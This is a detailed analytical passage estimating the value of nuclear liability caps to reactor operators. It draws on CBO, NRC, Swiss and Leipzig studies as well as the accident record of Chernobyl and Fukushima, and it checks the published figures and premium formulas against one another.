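The Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy as a side calculation in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Falk 2008), which compared the cost of power from new nuclear, coal and gas plants. The office needed to know whether the liability cap distorted the comparison. A box in the study's third chapter, *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, outlines the method. It defines the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for the $10 billion of cover that the law then required.

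The budget office took its accident probabilities from a 1990 NRC study of five American plants. It chose the results for Surry, in Virginia, because companies were planning several new reactors in parts of the Southeast with a similar population density. At Surry, an accident that began with faulty equipment or human error and killed more than ten people on average would happen at most once in a million years. The same limit applied to a fire that led to more than 1,000 deaths.

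A 1982 report for the Department of Energy had modeled a release at the Limerick plant, near Philadelphia. The office used that scenario to infer the cost of injuries and property damage from an accident at Surry. It assumed $5 million in liability for each death and $2.5 million for each injury.

The Congressional Budget Office concluded that an accident costing about $500 billion would happen 3 times in 100 million years. It put the expected cost at about $600,000 a year, which is 0.008 cents per kWh for a 1-gigawatt reactor. It left out accidents that kill nobody because the existing $10 billion in coverage might be enough for them.

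These figures are inconsistent. Multiplying a probability of three in 100 million by $500 billion gives an expected cost of $15,000, not $600,000. For the expected cost to be $600,000, a $500 billion accident would have to occur about 1.2 times in a million years, which is 40 times as often.

One possible explanation is that the $600,000 also includes other fatal accidents, which would have to contribute $585,000 a year. If their combined frequency were two in a million, matching the two limits for Surry, they would cost about $290 billion each on average. The deaths from a fire that killed 1,000 people would account for $5 billion, so injuries and property damage would have to account for nearly all of the $290 billion. This remains possible because the box does not list the costs of these accidents.

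A simpler explanation is that the office may have added up the losses over a plant's life and mistaken the total for a yearly figure. Forty years at $15,000 a year comes to exactly $600,000, and elsewhere in the chapter the office assumed that a plant would close 40 years after construction. The exact match is weaker evidence than it looks because both inputs are rounded, but no other step in the published method produces a factor of 40. If this explanation is right, the office's own assumptions imply a subsidy of $15,000 per reactor-year, or 0.0002 cents per kWh.

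The office's main finding holds either way. It calculated that even if the true cost were ten times higher, the premium would be $6 million a year and would raise the cost of new nuclear power by only 1 percent. This implies a total cost of $600 million a year, or 7.6 cents per kWh for a 1-gigawatt reactor and 5.6 cents for a 1,350-megawatt one. Both are reasonable for a new plant in 2006 dollars.

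Whether $6 million is a high estimate depends on the accident probability. With a $10 billion cap, a $500 billion accident produces a subsidy of that size if it happens once in 82,000 reactor-years, or about once every 870 years across today's 94 operating reactors. If such accidents are more frequent, the 1 percent limit is wrong.

The values for deaths and injuries matter almost as much. At the budget office's values, the 45,000 deaths and 100,000 severe injuries in Denenberg's $40 billion accident would cost $475 billion. Adding the old figure of $17 billion for property gives $492 billion, so two accidents whose estimated costs differ twelvefold may be about equally severe. Courts might award less than these values, particularly to people who develop cancer decades later and have to prove that radiation caused it.

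Leaving out nonfatal accidents is harder to defend. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion. They list the costs of supporting evacuees, decontamination, replacement power and lost reputation, all of which can arise without any radiation deaths. An operator would not be liable to others for all of these costs, but evacuation and cleanup alone can cost more than $10 billion. If a nonfatal accident costing $50 billion happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, it would add $400,000 a year per reactor to the subsidy.

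The office quotes probabilities for internal failures and fire but not for earthquakes. It also applied results for an old reactor to new ones, which probably overstates their risk. In a footnote, the office warns that it meant the $600,000 figure to test how sensitive power costs are to the liability limit, not to estimate expected liability precisely. People who multiply the figure by the number of existing reactors are using it for something the office did not attempt.

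### What newer American studies would change

The report by Arceneaux and colleagues has better data on existing reactors. When owners apply to extend a reactor's license, they submit a safety study to the NRC. The report gives the frequency and cost of the costliest accident in these studies for eight reactors at five plants. The frequencies are in percent per year, so a reader who overlooks the percent sign will overestimate them by a factor of 100.

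The last column of the table below shows each probability multiplied by the part of the loss above $13.4 billion, the cap in 2020. Costs are in 2019 dollars.

| Reactor | Cost of the costliest accident | Probability per reactor-year | Expected loss above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 2 | $56.8 billion | 1 in 139,000 | $312,000 |
| Indian Point 2 | $42.2 billion | 1 in 1,540,000 | $19,000 |
| Indian Point 3 | $36.8 billion | 1 in 1,060,000 | $22,000 |
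| Waterford 3 | $29.7 billion | 1 in 532,000 | $31,000 |
| Sequoyah 1 | $12.0 billion | 1 in 155,000 | $0 |
| Sequoyah 2 | $12.0 billion | 1 in 135,000 | $0 |
| Nine Mile Point 2 | $10.9 billion | 1 in 147,000 | $0 |
| Nine Mile Point 1 | $6.05 billion | 1 in 324,000 | $0 |

The average subsidy is about $48,000 per reactor-year, and Fermi 2 in Michigan accounts for four-fifths of the total. These accidents are 22 to 247 times as likely as the budget office's $500 billion accident and cost 1/83 to 1/9 as much. Using them would put the subsidy below the office's published $600,000 at every reactor in the table. If the office's inputs really imply $15,000, the subsidy would be above that figure at the four reactors where the loss exceeds the cap.

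These amounts understate the full subsidy because they cover one accident per reactor and count only economic costs, not deaths and injuries. At Fermi 2, about 8,000 deaths valued at $5 million each would raise the expected excess loss to $600,000. Reaching $6 million would take about 158,000 deaths, so the budget office's 1 percent limit looks fairly safe if the owners' probabilities are right.

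Arceneaux and colleagues did not expect an American accident to cause economic damage on the scale of Fukushima, but they accepted that the uncertainties were large enough for losses to exceed the available funds. If the worst accident at Fermi 2 cost $200 billion instead of $56.8 billion, the expected excess loss would be $1.3 million, or 0.02 cents per kWh.

The final report kept the same range of accident costs. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the NRC still saw no need to change the cap because the law already provides for Congress to act when losses exceed it. This conclusion concerns whether victims could get compensation and doesn't settle how much the cap is worth to operators.

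Insurers have less confidence in such numbers. The report's discussion of insurance, much of it contributed by the insurance pool American Nuclear Insurers, describes actuarial assessments of nuclear risk as "not possible." The pool sets its rates by judgment because it has no significant history of losses to model.

The NRC has also been replacing the 1990 study that supplied the probabilities for Surry. The new study looks at a plant with two reactors and covers accidents during shutdown, accidents at more than one reactor at once, and releases from stored fuel, all of which the 1990 study left out. It also covers fires, earthquakes and high winds. The NRC's *Master List of L3PRA Project Public Reports (Drafts for Comment)* shows drafts released between April 2022 and September 2025.

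In their overview of internal failures and floods, Sancaktar and colleagues found that the plant had "substantial margin" to the NRC's safety goals. They first modeled the plant as it was in 2012, then added improved pump seals and the portable backup equipment that American plants acquired after Fukushima. Both changes reduced the risk. They warned that they had to simplify parts of the analysis because time, resources and plant information were limited.

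The subsidy can be more than negligible even for a plant that meets the safety goals, because the goals limit the risk to each individual rather than the total damage. The limit for cancer is two deaths per million people per year. A plant that just met this limit, with 100,000 people living within ten miles, would cause an average of 0.2 cancer deaths a year, worth $1 million at the budget office's value of a life. Part of that sum would fall below the liability cap, but the sum also excludes contaminated land and any deaths farther away.

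The new study could therefore raise or lower the budget office's figure, because accidents that the 1990 study ignored would raise it and the newer equipment would lower it. Stored fuel is one example of how much the wider scope could matter. In 2014 the NRC studied a fuel pool at one plant and estimated the chance of a release after a severe earthquake at about one in 10 million per year or less, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. If such a release cost $500 billion, a chance of one in 10 million would add $50,000 a year. This is small next to $600,000 but more than three times $15,000.

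### The Swiss estimate for new reactors

In March 2026 economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, announced the results of a study it had commissioned from Hato Schmeiser, who heads the University of St. Gallen's institute for insurance economics. Schmeiser had worked on nuclear insurance for the Swiss government in 2009. He calculated that insurers would theoretically charge 0.000009 to 0.00009 centimes per kWh to cover a new generation 3+ reactor, the latest type, according to economiesuisse's *Study shows in figures for the first time* (2026). The public account of the study comes from economiesuisse, which paid for it, and Schmeiser supplies the study itself on request.

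For a 1-gigawatt reactor, these premiums range from 710 to 7,100 francs a year. Switzerland would pay between 2,700 and 27,000 francs a year for 30 billion kWh of nuclear power, which agrees with the federation's range of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands. The implicit subsidy would be smaller than the premium, because the premium covers the whole risk and the American estimates count only the losses above a cap.

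economiesuisse attributes the result mainly to the safety of new designs. According to the experts it cites, severe accidents at generation 3+ reactors are 100 times less likely than at Switzerland's existing plants as first built, and 10 times less likely than at those plants after their later upgrades. If the premium is proportional to this frequency, the original Swiss plants would cost between 71,000 and 710,000 francs a year to insure. The budget office's $600,000 is in the same region. Most of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from the assumed improvement in safety.

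That improvement is in the large early release frequency, one result of a study's second level. This is the frequency of accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave. It is a good measure of the danger to neighbors, but later releases can also contaminate farmland and towns. An insurer would need the frequency of all large releases, which a new design may not reduce by the same factor.

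If the whole premium paid for accidents costing 100 billion francs, it would imply one such accident every 14 million to 141 million reactor-years. That frequency is too low to check against experience. A 1 percent chance that the true frequency is one in 10,000 reactor-years would add 100,000 francs a year to the expected accident cost per reactor, at least 14 times the published premium.

The federation also reports that different assumptions about the size of the damage hardly affect the results. This can be true only in the sense that the premium stays small. For a given accident frequency, the expected loss, and therefore the premium, rises in proportion to the damage.

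economiesuisse argues that the result removes a common objection to new reactors, namely that they would be unaffordable if they had to pay for their own risk. It adds that dam owners do not insure against the collapse of a large dam either, and that the law should treat all energy sources alike. The comparison matters for deciding whether nuclear power has an unfair advantage over hydropower. It has no bearing on the size of the nuclear subsidy, since a second uninsured risk does not reduce the first.

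Schmeiser found that even 100 billion francs of cover was insurable in theory, but the federation acknowledges that insurers and capital markets might not supply very large sums in practice. Keeping the money available costs far more than 710 francs a year. The Swiss government allows for this cost when it sets the premium for the nuclear cover it provides itself. Prime Re Solutions' *Neue Bemessungsgrundlage für die Bundesprämie gemäss Kernenergiehaftpflichtgesetzgebung mit expertenbasierten EVT-Modell* (2025) proposes a method for the Swiss energy office in which the premium is the expected loss plus 25 percent of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely losses vary from year to year.

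For a rare accident of fixed size, the standard deviation is roughly the loss times the square root of its yearly probability. With a loss of 100 billion francs and a probability of one in 141 million, the standard deviation is about 8.4 million francs, and a 25 percent charge on it is 2.1 million. At one in 14 million, the charge is 6.7 million francs. The premium would then be 0.03 to 0.08 centimes per kWh, roughly a thousand to three thousand times what Schmeiser calculated. The Swiss energy office chose the 25 percent rate for cover of about 1.2 billion francs, so it may not suit a sum 80 times larger. Because the premium depends on the square root of the probability, a safer design that makes the accident 100 times rarer cuts the premium only tenfold.

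## Estimates based on accidents that have happened

Estimating the subsidy from past accidents avoids relying on safety studies, which can leave out the event that eventually wrecks a plant. This method divides the number of severe accidents so far by the reactor-years in which they happened, then multiplies that rate by the cost of such an accident above the cap. The result is a subsidy of about $18 million per reactor-year, or 0.23 cents per kWh, which is 30 times the Congressional Budget Office's published figure. Because the calculation uses only two accidents, chance alone could have made the result eight times too high or nearly four times too low.

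### Two large releases in 20,000 reactor-years

Two accidents at power reactors, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, have spread large amounts of radioactive material over the surrounding land. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) gives the total operating time of the world's power reactors by the end of 2011 as 14,766 reactor-years. With about 440 reactors operating since then, the total is now a little over 20,000.

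Two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is one in 10,000. If each costs $200 billion, roughly the damage that Arceneaux and colleagues gave for Fukushima, and the cap is $16 billion, then

S = (2 / 20,000) × ($200 billion − $16 billion) = $18.4 million per reactor-year

For a home that uses 10,000 kWh a year, this comes to about $23.

The Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare and independent events, shows how far luck could have distorted the count. If λ accidents are expected, the probability of exactly x accidents is e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!. Rose and Sweeting calculate a 95 percent interval by finding the λ that gives a 2.5 percent chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, and the λ that gives a 2.5 percent chance of a count at least as low. For two accidents, the interval is 0.24 to 7.2. The frequency could therefore be between one in 83,000 and one in 2,800, and the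 subsidy between $2.2 million and $66 million per reactor-year, or 0.03 to 0.84 cents per kWh. This interval allows only for luck, and assumes that every reactor has been equally dangerous in every year and that $200 billion is the right figure for the loss.

### Which accidents to count

Rose and Sweeting counted core melts, whether or not much radioactive material escaped. They found four in power reactors: at Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 percent interval from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548. At that rate, 443 reactors would have about three more core melts within 25 years.

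Multiplying one in 3,700 by $184 billion would overstate the subsidy, at $50 million. Only two of the four core melts caused a large release, and the claims from Three Mile Island were far below the cap.

Rose and Sweeting's *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016) used lists of nuclear accidents by the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list. It left out military and experimental reactors, including a demonstration reactor at Monroe, Michigan, that partly melted in 1966. It counted Fukushima's three reactors as one accident because the failures had a shared cause. The campaign group WISE counts them separately, which makes four meltdowns at the top level of the international severity scale. A book chapter on nuclear risk, *General Conclusions*, uses a wider count of 11 core melts. The resulting accident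 frequencies differ almost eightfold.

| What is counted | Events | Reactor-years | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large releases, one per site | 2 | about 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top-level meltdowns, one per reactor (WISE) | 4 | about 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Core melts in power reactors, one per site (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Core melts, widest count (*General Conclusions*) | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |

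Assigning the full $200 billion to each of Fukushima's three meltdowns would overstate the subsidy, because that was their combined cost. Counting the meltdowns separately is reasonable when comparing reactor failure rates. The number of reactors does affect the American cap, and applying the three-reactor limit of $47.8 billion to Fukushima lowers the subsidy estimate from $18.4 million to $16.8 million.

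All of these counts ignore when the accidents happened. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) rejected the usual Poisson and Bayesian methods, which treat accidents as independent of one another, and used a time-series model that gives older years progressively less weight (a Poisson exponentially weighted moving average). They found that Fukushima raised the risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten. In a plain count of 11 core melts, three of them at Fukushima, it raises the frequency by only about 38 percent.

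The tenfold increase reflects how low the estimate had fallen during the years without a core melt before 2011. The higher estimate can't be used as a long-run frequency, and a model of this kind lowers it again as more years pass without a core melt.

### What the accidents cost

Japan's economy ministry estimated the cost of Fukushima at 11 trillion yen in 2013 and 21.5 trillion in 2016 (Reuters, 2016). The second total included 7.9 trillion yen for compensation, 4 trillion for decontamination and 1.6 trillion for storing contaminated soil, according to WISE's *The economic impacts of the Fukushima disaster*. The remaining 8 trillion was for dismantling the plant. In December 2023 the government expected the cost to rise by another 1.9 trillion yen, because it had widened the criteria for compensation and fisheries were claiming for the release of treated water into the sea (The Japan Times,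 2023). Guava News' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026) still gave the resulting total of 23.4 trillion yen in March 2026.

Dismantling the plant is not damage to others, so its cost doesn't belong in a subsidy estimate. *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, reports that in November 2026 Japan's Board of Audit put the combined cost of compensation, decontamination and soil storage at 13.76 trillion yen, up from 12.32 trillion in 2021, and expected further increases. This is $120 billion at 115 yen to the dollar, the rate in late 2016, or $92 billion at 150 yen. The $200 billion in the example is close to the official total but well above the part an operator would owe to other people.

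Published costs for Chernobyl are much less certain. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled a database of 174 nuclear accidents in which Chernobyl cost roughly $30 billion in 2013 dollars. Their costs include lost property and output, emergency response, evacuation, cleanup, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. The Chernobyl figure is probably too low. They searched in English, which makes the costs of a Soviet accident harder to find, and 5,000 deaths at $6 million each would alone come to $30 billion. Using this figure cuts the subsidy in the example to $9.9 million, because Chernobyl would then have exceeded the cap by only $14 billion.

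France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, estimated the cost of a nuclear accident in France under two scenarios. In the milder one, a controlled release of radioactive material forces up to 10,000 people to leave their homes and costs about 120 billion euros, or 6 percent of France's yearly output, according to NucNet. In the severe one, a massive release displaces about 100,000 people and costs 430 billion euros, or 20 percent of output, according to SEJ's *Major Nuclear Accident Would Cost France $580 Billion*.

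These totals cover far more than a court would order an operator to pay. IRSN (2014) included health and psychological harm and relocation, but also lost tourism, lost exports, damage at the plant and the effect on France's other reactors. According to IRSN, the radiological consequences of a controlled release are small compared with the other costs, so most of the 120 billion euros might never become a liability claim. However, the calculations leave out damage in neighboring countries, as Argia noted.

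IRSN's earlier estimates were much higher. According to Energia.gr, a 2007 IRSN report put the cost of an accident at the Dampierre plant at 760 billion euros, and at 5.8 trillion euros in the worst case. The worst-case figure is close to the 6.09 trillion euros that actuaries in Leipzig assumed in their premium calculation.

The table shows how the choice of loss changes the subsidy if the frequency stays at one in 10,000.

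| Loss per accident | Subsidy per reactor-year | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, damage to others ($92–120 billion) | $7.6–10.4 million | 0.10–0.13 |
| Fukushima, official total ($156–203 billion) | $14.0–18.7 million | 0.18–0.24 |
| IRSN's massive release ($580 billion) | $56 million | 0.72 |

### Using smaller accidents to estimate the large ones

Two accidents are too few to show how likely a $1 trillion loss is. Wheatley and colleagues tried to solve this by fitting a curve to many smaller accidents. Their database covers accidents that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, at uranium mines, fuel factories and waste sites as well as reactors. They fitted the curve only to accidents costing at least $20 million, since smaller ones often go unreported.

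They found that accidents above this threshold had become rarer, dropping sharply after Chernobyl and then settling at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year. The sizes changed too. The median fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest accidents became larger. For the period since 1980, the probability that an accident costs more than x is about

P(cost > x) = (x / $20 million)^(−0.55)

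This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.55, so a loss ten times larger is only about 3.5 times rarer. Because the exponent is below 1, the result again depends on the maximum possible loss, and Wheatley and colleagues saw no sign of a maximum in the data. They pointed out that losing a city such as New York or Zurich could cost tens of trillions.

Their curve implies the following subsidies, with 0.0025 accidents per reactor-year, a cap of $16 billion and no accident above the ceiling.

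| Worst-case ceiling | Subsidy per reactor-year | Cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $1.9 million | 0.02 |
| $2 trillion | $8.7 million | 0.11 |
| $20 trillion | $28 million | 0.36 |

The largest accidents may not follow this curve. Wheatley and colleagues called such outliers "dragon kings" and looked for them in the amount of radioactive material released. Four accidents, including Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island, formed a cluster well above the trend of the others, and a statistical test gave a 4 percent probability of this arising by chance. The evidence for outliers in cost was weaker, with a probability of around 10 percent. They also modeled a heavier tail for losses above $1.1 billion, with an exponent of 0.4. With that tail and the upper accident rate, an accident at least as costly as Fukushima would happen about once in 75 years across 388 reactors.

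Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) updated their analysis to cover 216 accidents in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, and put the chance of an accident with losses the size of Fukushima's at 50 percent over 60 to 150 years. This works out to between one in 34,000 and one in 84,000 reactor-years, which is lower than the simple count of one in 10,000, partly because the estimate is for a loss as large as Fukushima's. In the earlier paper, they had warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty."

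The costs in the database are also a poor measure of liability. Three Mile Island is listed at about $11 billion, over 400 times what insurers paid to settle the damage claims, because most of the loss was the company's own. If costs to other people are a smaller share of the total in minor accidents than in disasters, a curve fitted to total costs will have the wrong slope for a subsidy estimate.

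### Whether old accidents are a guide to present reactors

Chernobyl was a Soviet graphite-moderated reactor of a type that no American company operates. Leaving it out, with the reactor-years unchanged, halves the estimate to $9.2 million per reactor-year. It also widens the 95 percent interval to between $230,000 and $51 million, because a single accident is weak evidence of a frequency. Using only American experience does not make the estimate more precise. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years without a large release, but the frequency could still be as high as one in 1,700 reactor-years, which would make the subsidy about $110 million per reactor-year.

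Reactors have also become safer. Each major accident led to changes elsewhere. Three Mile Island brought full-scale control room simulators and new emergency procedures, and Fukushima led to designs that can cool the core without outside power. Rose and Sweeting found that reported incidents and accidents in Sovacool's list fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. The Guardian's shorter list of more serious events showed no clear trend after the first 500 reactor-years. Reporting is also uneven. The United States had 54 known accidents, compared with the roughly 15 that the pattern in other countries would predict.

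Fewer small accidents don't guarantee fewer catastrophes. Wheatley and colleagues found that the tail of the severity distribution had grown heavier as minor accidents became rarer. The period since Fukushima is too short to show whether large releases have become less frequent. If they still happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in the roughly 5,200 reactor-years since 2011 was 59 percent. If upgrades have made them ten times rarer, the chance was 95 percent, which is only 1.6 times as high.

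The newest reactor designs may have much lower accident frequencies, but they have little operating history. Estimates of the cap's value for these designs therefore have to rely on safety studies. Such studies' forecasts for older reactors can at least be compared with the accident record.

### Why the record and the safety studies disagree

For core melts, the disagreement is fairly small. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave a probability of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, according to Rose and Sweeting. Later German and American studies gave averages from one in 250,000 to one in 2,900, depending on the plant. The observed rate of one in 3,700 is near the top of this range.

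If the chance of a core melt had been one in 20,000 per reactor-year for all the world's reactors, the chance of four or more by the end of 2011 would have been 0.7 percent. That is good evidence against using the estimate as a world average. But the study was about American reactors, which had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years by Rose and Sweeting's count. At one in 20,000, the chance of at least one was 17 percent, which is too high to refute the estimate. Including the demonstration reactor at Monroe brings the count to two, and the chance of at least two was only 1.5 percent.

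The gap is much wider for large releases. Bizet and Lévêque (2016) compared a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year from past events with one in a million from safety studies. For 400 reactors, these frequencies imply a major accident every 25 years and every 2,500 years on average, respectively. If the frequency were one in a million, the probability of two or more large releases in 20,000 reactor-years would be about one in 5,000. The budget office's and Schmeiser's estimates are based on even lower frequencies.

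Much of the gap seems to arise after the core has melted. Two of the four core melts that Rose and Sweeting count led to a large release. If the probability of a melt were one in 20,000 and that of a large release one in a million, only one melt in 50 would lead to a large release. The two probabilities come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that containment has failed more often than the models imply.

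Some of the disagreement arises because a safety study describes one plant, while the record averages over all plants. If 95 percent of reactors had an accident frequency of one in a million and the other 5 percent had one in 500, the average would be about one in 10,000, and the studies of the safer plants would still be correct. Specialists also told critics that most studies cover only normal operation or failures that start inside the plant, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledged. This is a fair defense of the method, but a subsidy estimate has to include every cause of damage.

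Bayesian updating is a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It starts from a probability based on the safety studies and adjusts it for the accidents that happened. In a common version, the analyst treats the safety study as if it were earlier experience of a accidents in b reactor-years. After two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, the combined frequency is

(a + 2) / (b + 20,000)

A safety study result of one in a million sets the ratio of a to b, but not how much experience the study should count as. The table uses the same $184 billion excess as before.

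| Experience the safety study is worth | Combined frequency | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accident in 1,000,000 reactor-years | 1 in 340,000 | $0.5 million |
| 0.1 accidents in 100,000 | 1 in 57,000 | $3.2 million |
| 0.01 accidents in 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | $12.3 million |

The result varies more than twentyfold, depending only on the weight given to the safety study. Combining the evidence makes the choice of weight explicit but doesn't determine which weight is right. The rows range from the first, for readers who think such studies capture nearly every way a reactor can fail, to the last, for those who see Fukushima as proof that the studies miss some causes.

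More operating experience will improve the estimates only slowly. Ruling out a frequency of one large release in 10,000 reactor-years at the usual 95 percent confidence level would require about 30,000 more reactor-years without one, or 68 years at the present number of reactors.

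## Premiums calculated by actuaries and the charge for bearing risk

An insurer that expected to pay out $600,000 a year for a reactor would add a charge for bearing risk, because it would pay nothing in almost every year but could suddenly owe $500 billion. Most estimates based on safety studies or past accidents leave this charge out, although it can matter as much as the accident frequency. The formula that the Swiss government plans to use for its own nuclear cover would raise the Congressional Budget Office's $600,000 to about $137 million.

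The highest published premium, €19.5 billion a year for one German reactor, is a payment into a savings plan, not a charge for bearing risk.

### The Leipzig study's savings plan

In *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks that result*, Günther, Karau and colleagues (2011) calculated what it would cost to insure the full damage from a nuclear accident, not only the €2.5 billion that German law required. They combined published estimates of the damage and likelihood of a disaster with their own assumptions, and they considered terrorism and computer viruses, which safety studies usually omit. Versicherungsforen Leipzig, an insurance research company that grew out of the University of Leipzig, published the study three weeks after the Fukushima accident began. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose members compete with nuclear power, had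 commissioned it.

The actuaries put the sum to be insured at €6,090 billion. This is an estimate of the largest loss, not the loss from a typical severe accident, and it is 14 times what the French institute IRSN calculated for a massive release of radioactive material.

The step from this loss to a yearly premium is a savings formula. To have a sum M after n years at interest rate r, a saver must pay in each year

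M × r / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

With M at €6,090 billion, r at 2 percent and n at 100 years, the payment is €19.5 billion, the study's main figure. With n at 1,000 years, it is €305.83, which matches another of the study's figures to the cent, so the interest rate must have been 2 percent.

The prices per kWh are based on the output of Germany's 17 reactors, which generated about 140.6 billion kWh in 2010. If they all paid into one fund, €19.5 billion a year would add €0.139 to each kWh. If every reactor filled its own fund, the addition would be 17 times as large, or €2.36. The study's range runs between these two figures, and its range for a ten-year plan also runs from one shared fund to separate funds.

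| Time to fill the fund | Yearly payment per fund | One fund for all reactors, per kWh | One fund per reactor, per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | €305.83 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 100 years | €19.5 billion | €0.139 | €2.36 |
| 10 years | €556 billion | €3.96 | €67.3 |

In the last case the 17 reactors would together pay in about €9.5 trillion a year, more than three times Germany's yearly output.

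A savings plan is a poor substitute for a premium because the payment depends on the time allowed, not on the chance of an accident. Günther and colleagues link their lowest figures, €0.01 to €305.83 a year, to the probability of a disaster, but they appear to have turned a one-in-1,000 yearly chance into 1,000 years of saving. If a €6,090 billion accident happened once in 1,000 years, the expected loss would be €6.09 billion a year, about 20 million times the €305.83 payment. The plan works only if no accident happens before the fund is full, and after ten years the fund would hold about €3,350.

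Over 100 years the error is in the opposite direction. An expected loss of €19.5 billion a year per reactor would require a €6,090 billion accident once in 312 reactor-years, or every 18 years in a country with 17 reactors. An operator that had no accident would own €6,090 billion at the end of the century, two-thirds of it interest. Because the operator keeps these savings, the payments are not a cost in the same sense as an insurance premium, which is gone at the end of the year.

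If such an accident instead happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected loss is €61 million a year per reactor, or about 0.7 euro cents per kWh. This is 1/320 of the study's premium. pv magazine's *True cost of nuclear examined in new study* cited estimates that German operators earned €1 million a day from each plant, so €61 million would still take a sixth of the annual profit. At one in 10,000, the frequency of large releases in the worldwide record, the expected loss would be €609 million, more than the profit. But that frequency covers all large releases, and neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima came close to costing €6,090 billion.

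The study's conclusion about insurability is easier to defend than its prices. According to pv magazine, the study found that "in practical terms nuclear disasters are not insurable," because the maximum damage is extreme and the probability is hard to estimate. It also recommended counting the premium among the external costs of nuclear power, which fall on people who neither make nor buy the electricity. But the €19.5 billion figure is not a valid external cost because it does not reflect how likely the damage is.

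### An all-or-nothing premium in Switzerland

The Swiss government has to calculate real nuclear premiums. Operators must have cover for €1.2 billion, plus 10 percent for interest and court costs. Private insurers provide most of this cover, and the government charges a premium to provide the rest, according to UVEK's *Erläuterungen zur Revision vom November 2026 der KHV* (2026), the energy ministry's notes on a planned change to the liability ordinance. The premium shows how a government that carries nuclear risk has tried to price it without claims data. It is not an estimate of the implicit subsidy, because it doesn't pay for anything above €1.2 billion.

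Schmeiser and Gatzert (2009), in *Berechnung der Bundesprämie im Entwurf der Kernenergiehaftpflichtverordnung*, proposed a simple model for the energy office in which each year has either no accident or one that uses up all the cover. The expected annual loss is the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the layer.

They inferred the probability from existing premiums. Until 2001 an operator paid the government 1.5 million francs a year for 1 billion francs of cover against war, extraordinary natural events and late claims. Dividing the premium by the cover gives an annual probability of 0.15 percent, or one event in 667 years. In another example, a private insurer expects to pay 2 million francs a year on 1 billion francs of cover, which implies one event in 500 years. The government was planning to raise the cover to 1.8 billion francs. At one event in 500 years, the additional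 800 million would cost 1.6 million a year.

Schmeiser and Gatzert compared this model with fitted curves and with simple surcharges on existing premiums. The table gives their results for one plant, in millions of francs a year. The middle column shows the results for the new layer of cover on risks that private insurers already insured up to 1 billion francs.

| Method | Layer from 1 to 1.8 billion francs | Whole federal premium |
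|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic curve | 0.029–0.084 | 1.85–2.37 |
| Pareto curve | 0.029–0.090 | 1.95–2.69 |
| Surcharges on existing premiums | 0.29–0.53 | 2.32–2.68 |
| All-or-nothing, with odds 10 percent lower for the larger cover | 0.865 | 3.75 |

They accepted that curves are scientifically better in principle but recommended the all-or-nothing model. No loss data existed to fit a curve, so they thought a curve's results would have false precision. The all-or-nothing model was also easier to write into law, and it avoided a separate estimate of environmental damage, for which they had no experience.

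Their doubts about the curves were reasonable. The log-logistic curve, the type that Dubin and Rothwell used for the United States, put a probability of more than 45 percent on damage below 1 million francs, which left very little probability for the layer above 1 billion. The curve was also insensitive to the worst case. One test changed the worst case for the risks that private insurers excluded from a loss of 20 billion francs with a probability of one in a million to a loss of 4,300 billion with a probability of 6.3 in a million. That part of the premium rose by only 28 percent, because the government would never pay more than 1.8 billion. The expected loss from the larger scenario is 27 million francs a year, nearly all of it above the cover. A premium for limited cover can therefore be stable while the value of the uninsured part changes greatly.

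But the all-or-nothing model still makes an assumption about the size of accidents. It treats a loss that exhausts the cover as no rarer than a smaller claim, as Denenberg did in 1973. The resulting error is limited as long as the layer of cover is narrow. At a rate of one event in 667 years, 100 billion francs of cover would have an expected loss of 150 million francs a year, whereas Schmeiser's 2026 study for economiesuisse arrived at a premium of 710 to 7,100 francs for that much cover at a new reactor.

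The accident record also suggests that one in 667 is too high. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce 30 cases in which war, natural disasters or late claims exhausted the cover. Fukushima is the only accident on that scale caused by a natural disaster. Much of the old premium probably paid for something other than expected claims.

Premiums can also omit a risk. According to the *Studienbericht* (2013) that Schmeiser and Joël Wagner wrote for the Swiss energy office (BFE), private insurers believed they owed at most 30 million francs for damage from radiation within the legal limits. The 30 million franc limit had no legal force, so the insurers had been covering such damage up to 1.1 billion francs without an adequate charge. They then asked for a charge equal to about 2 percent of their existing premium to cover half of that sum.

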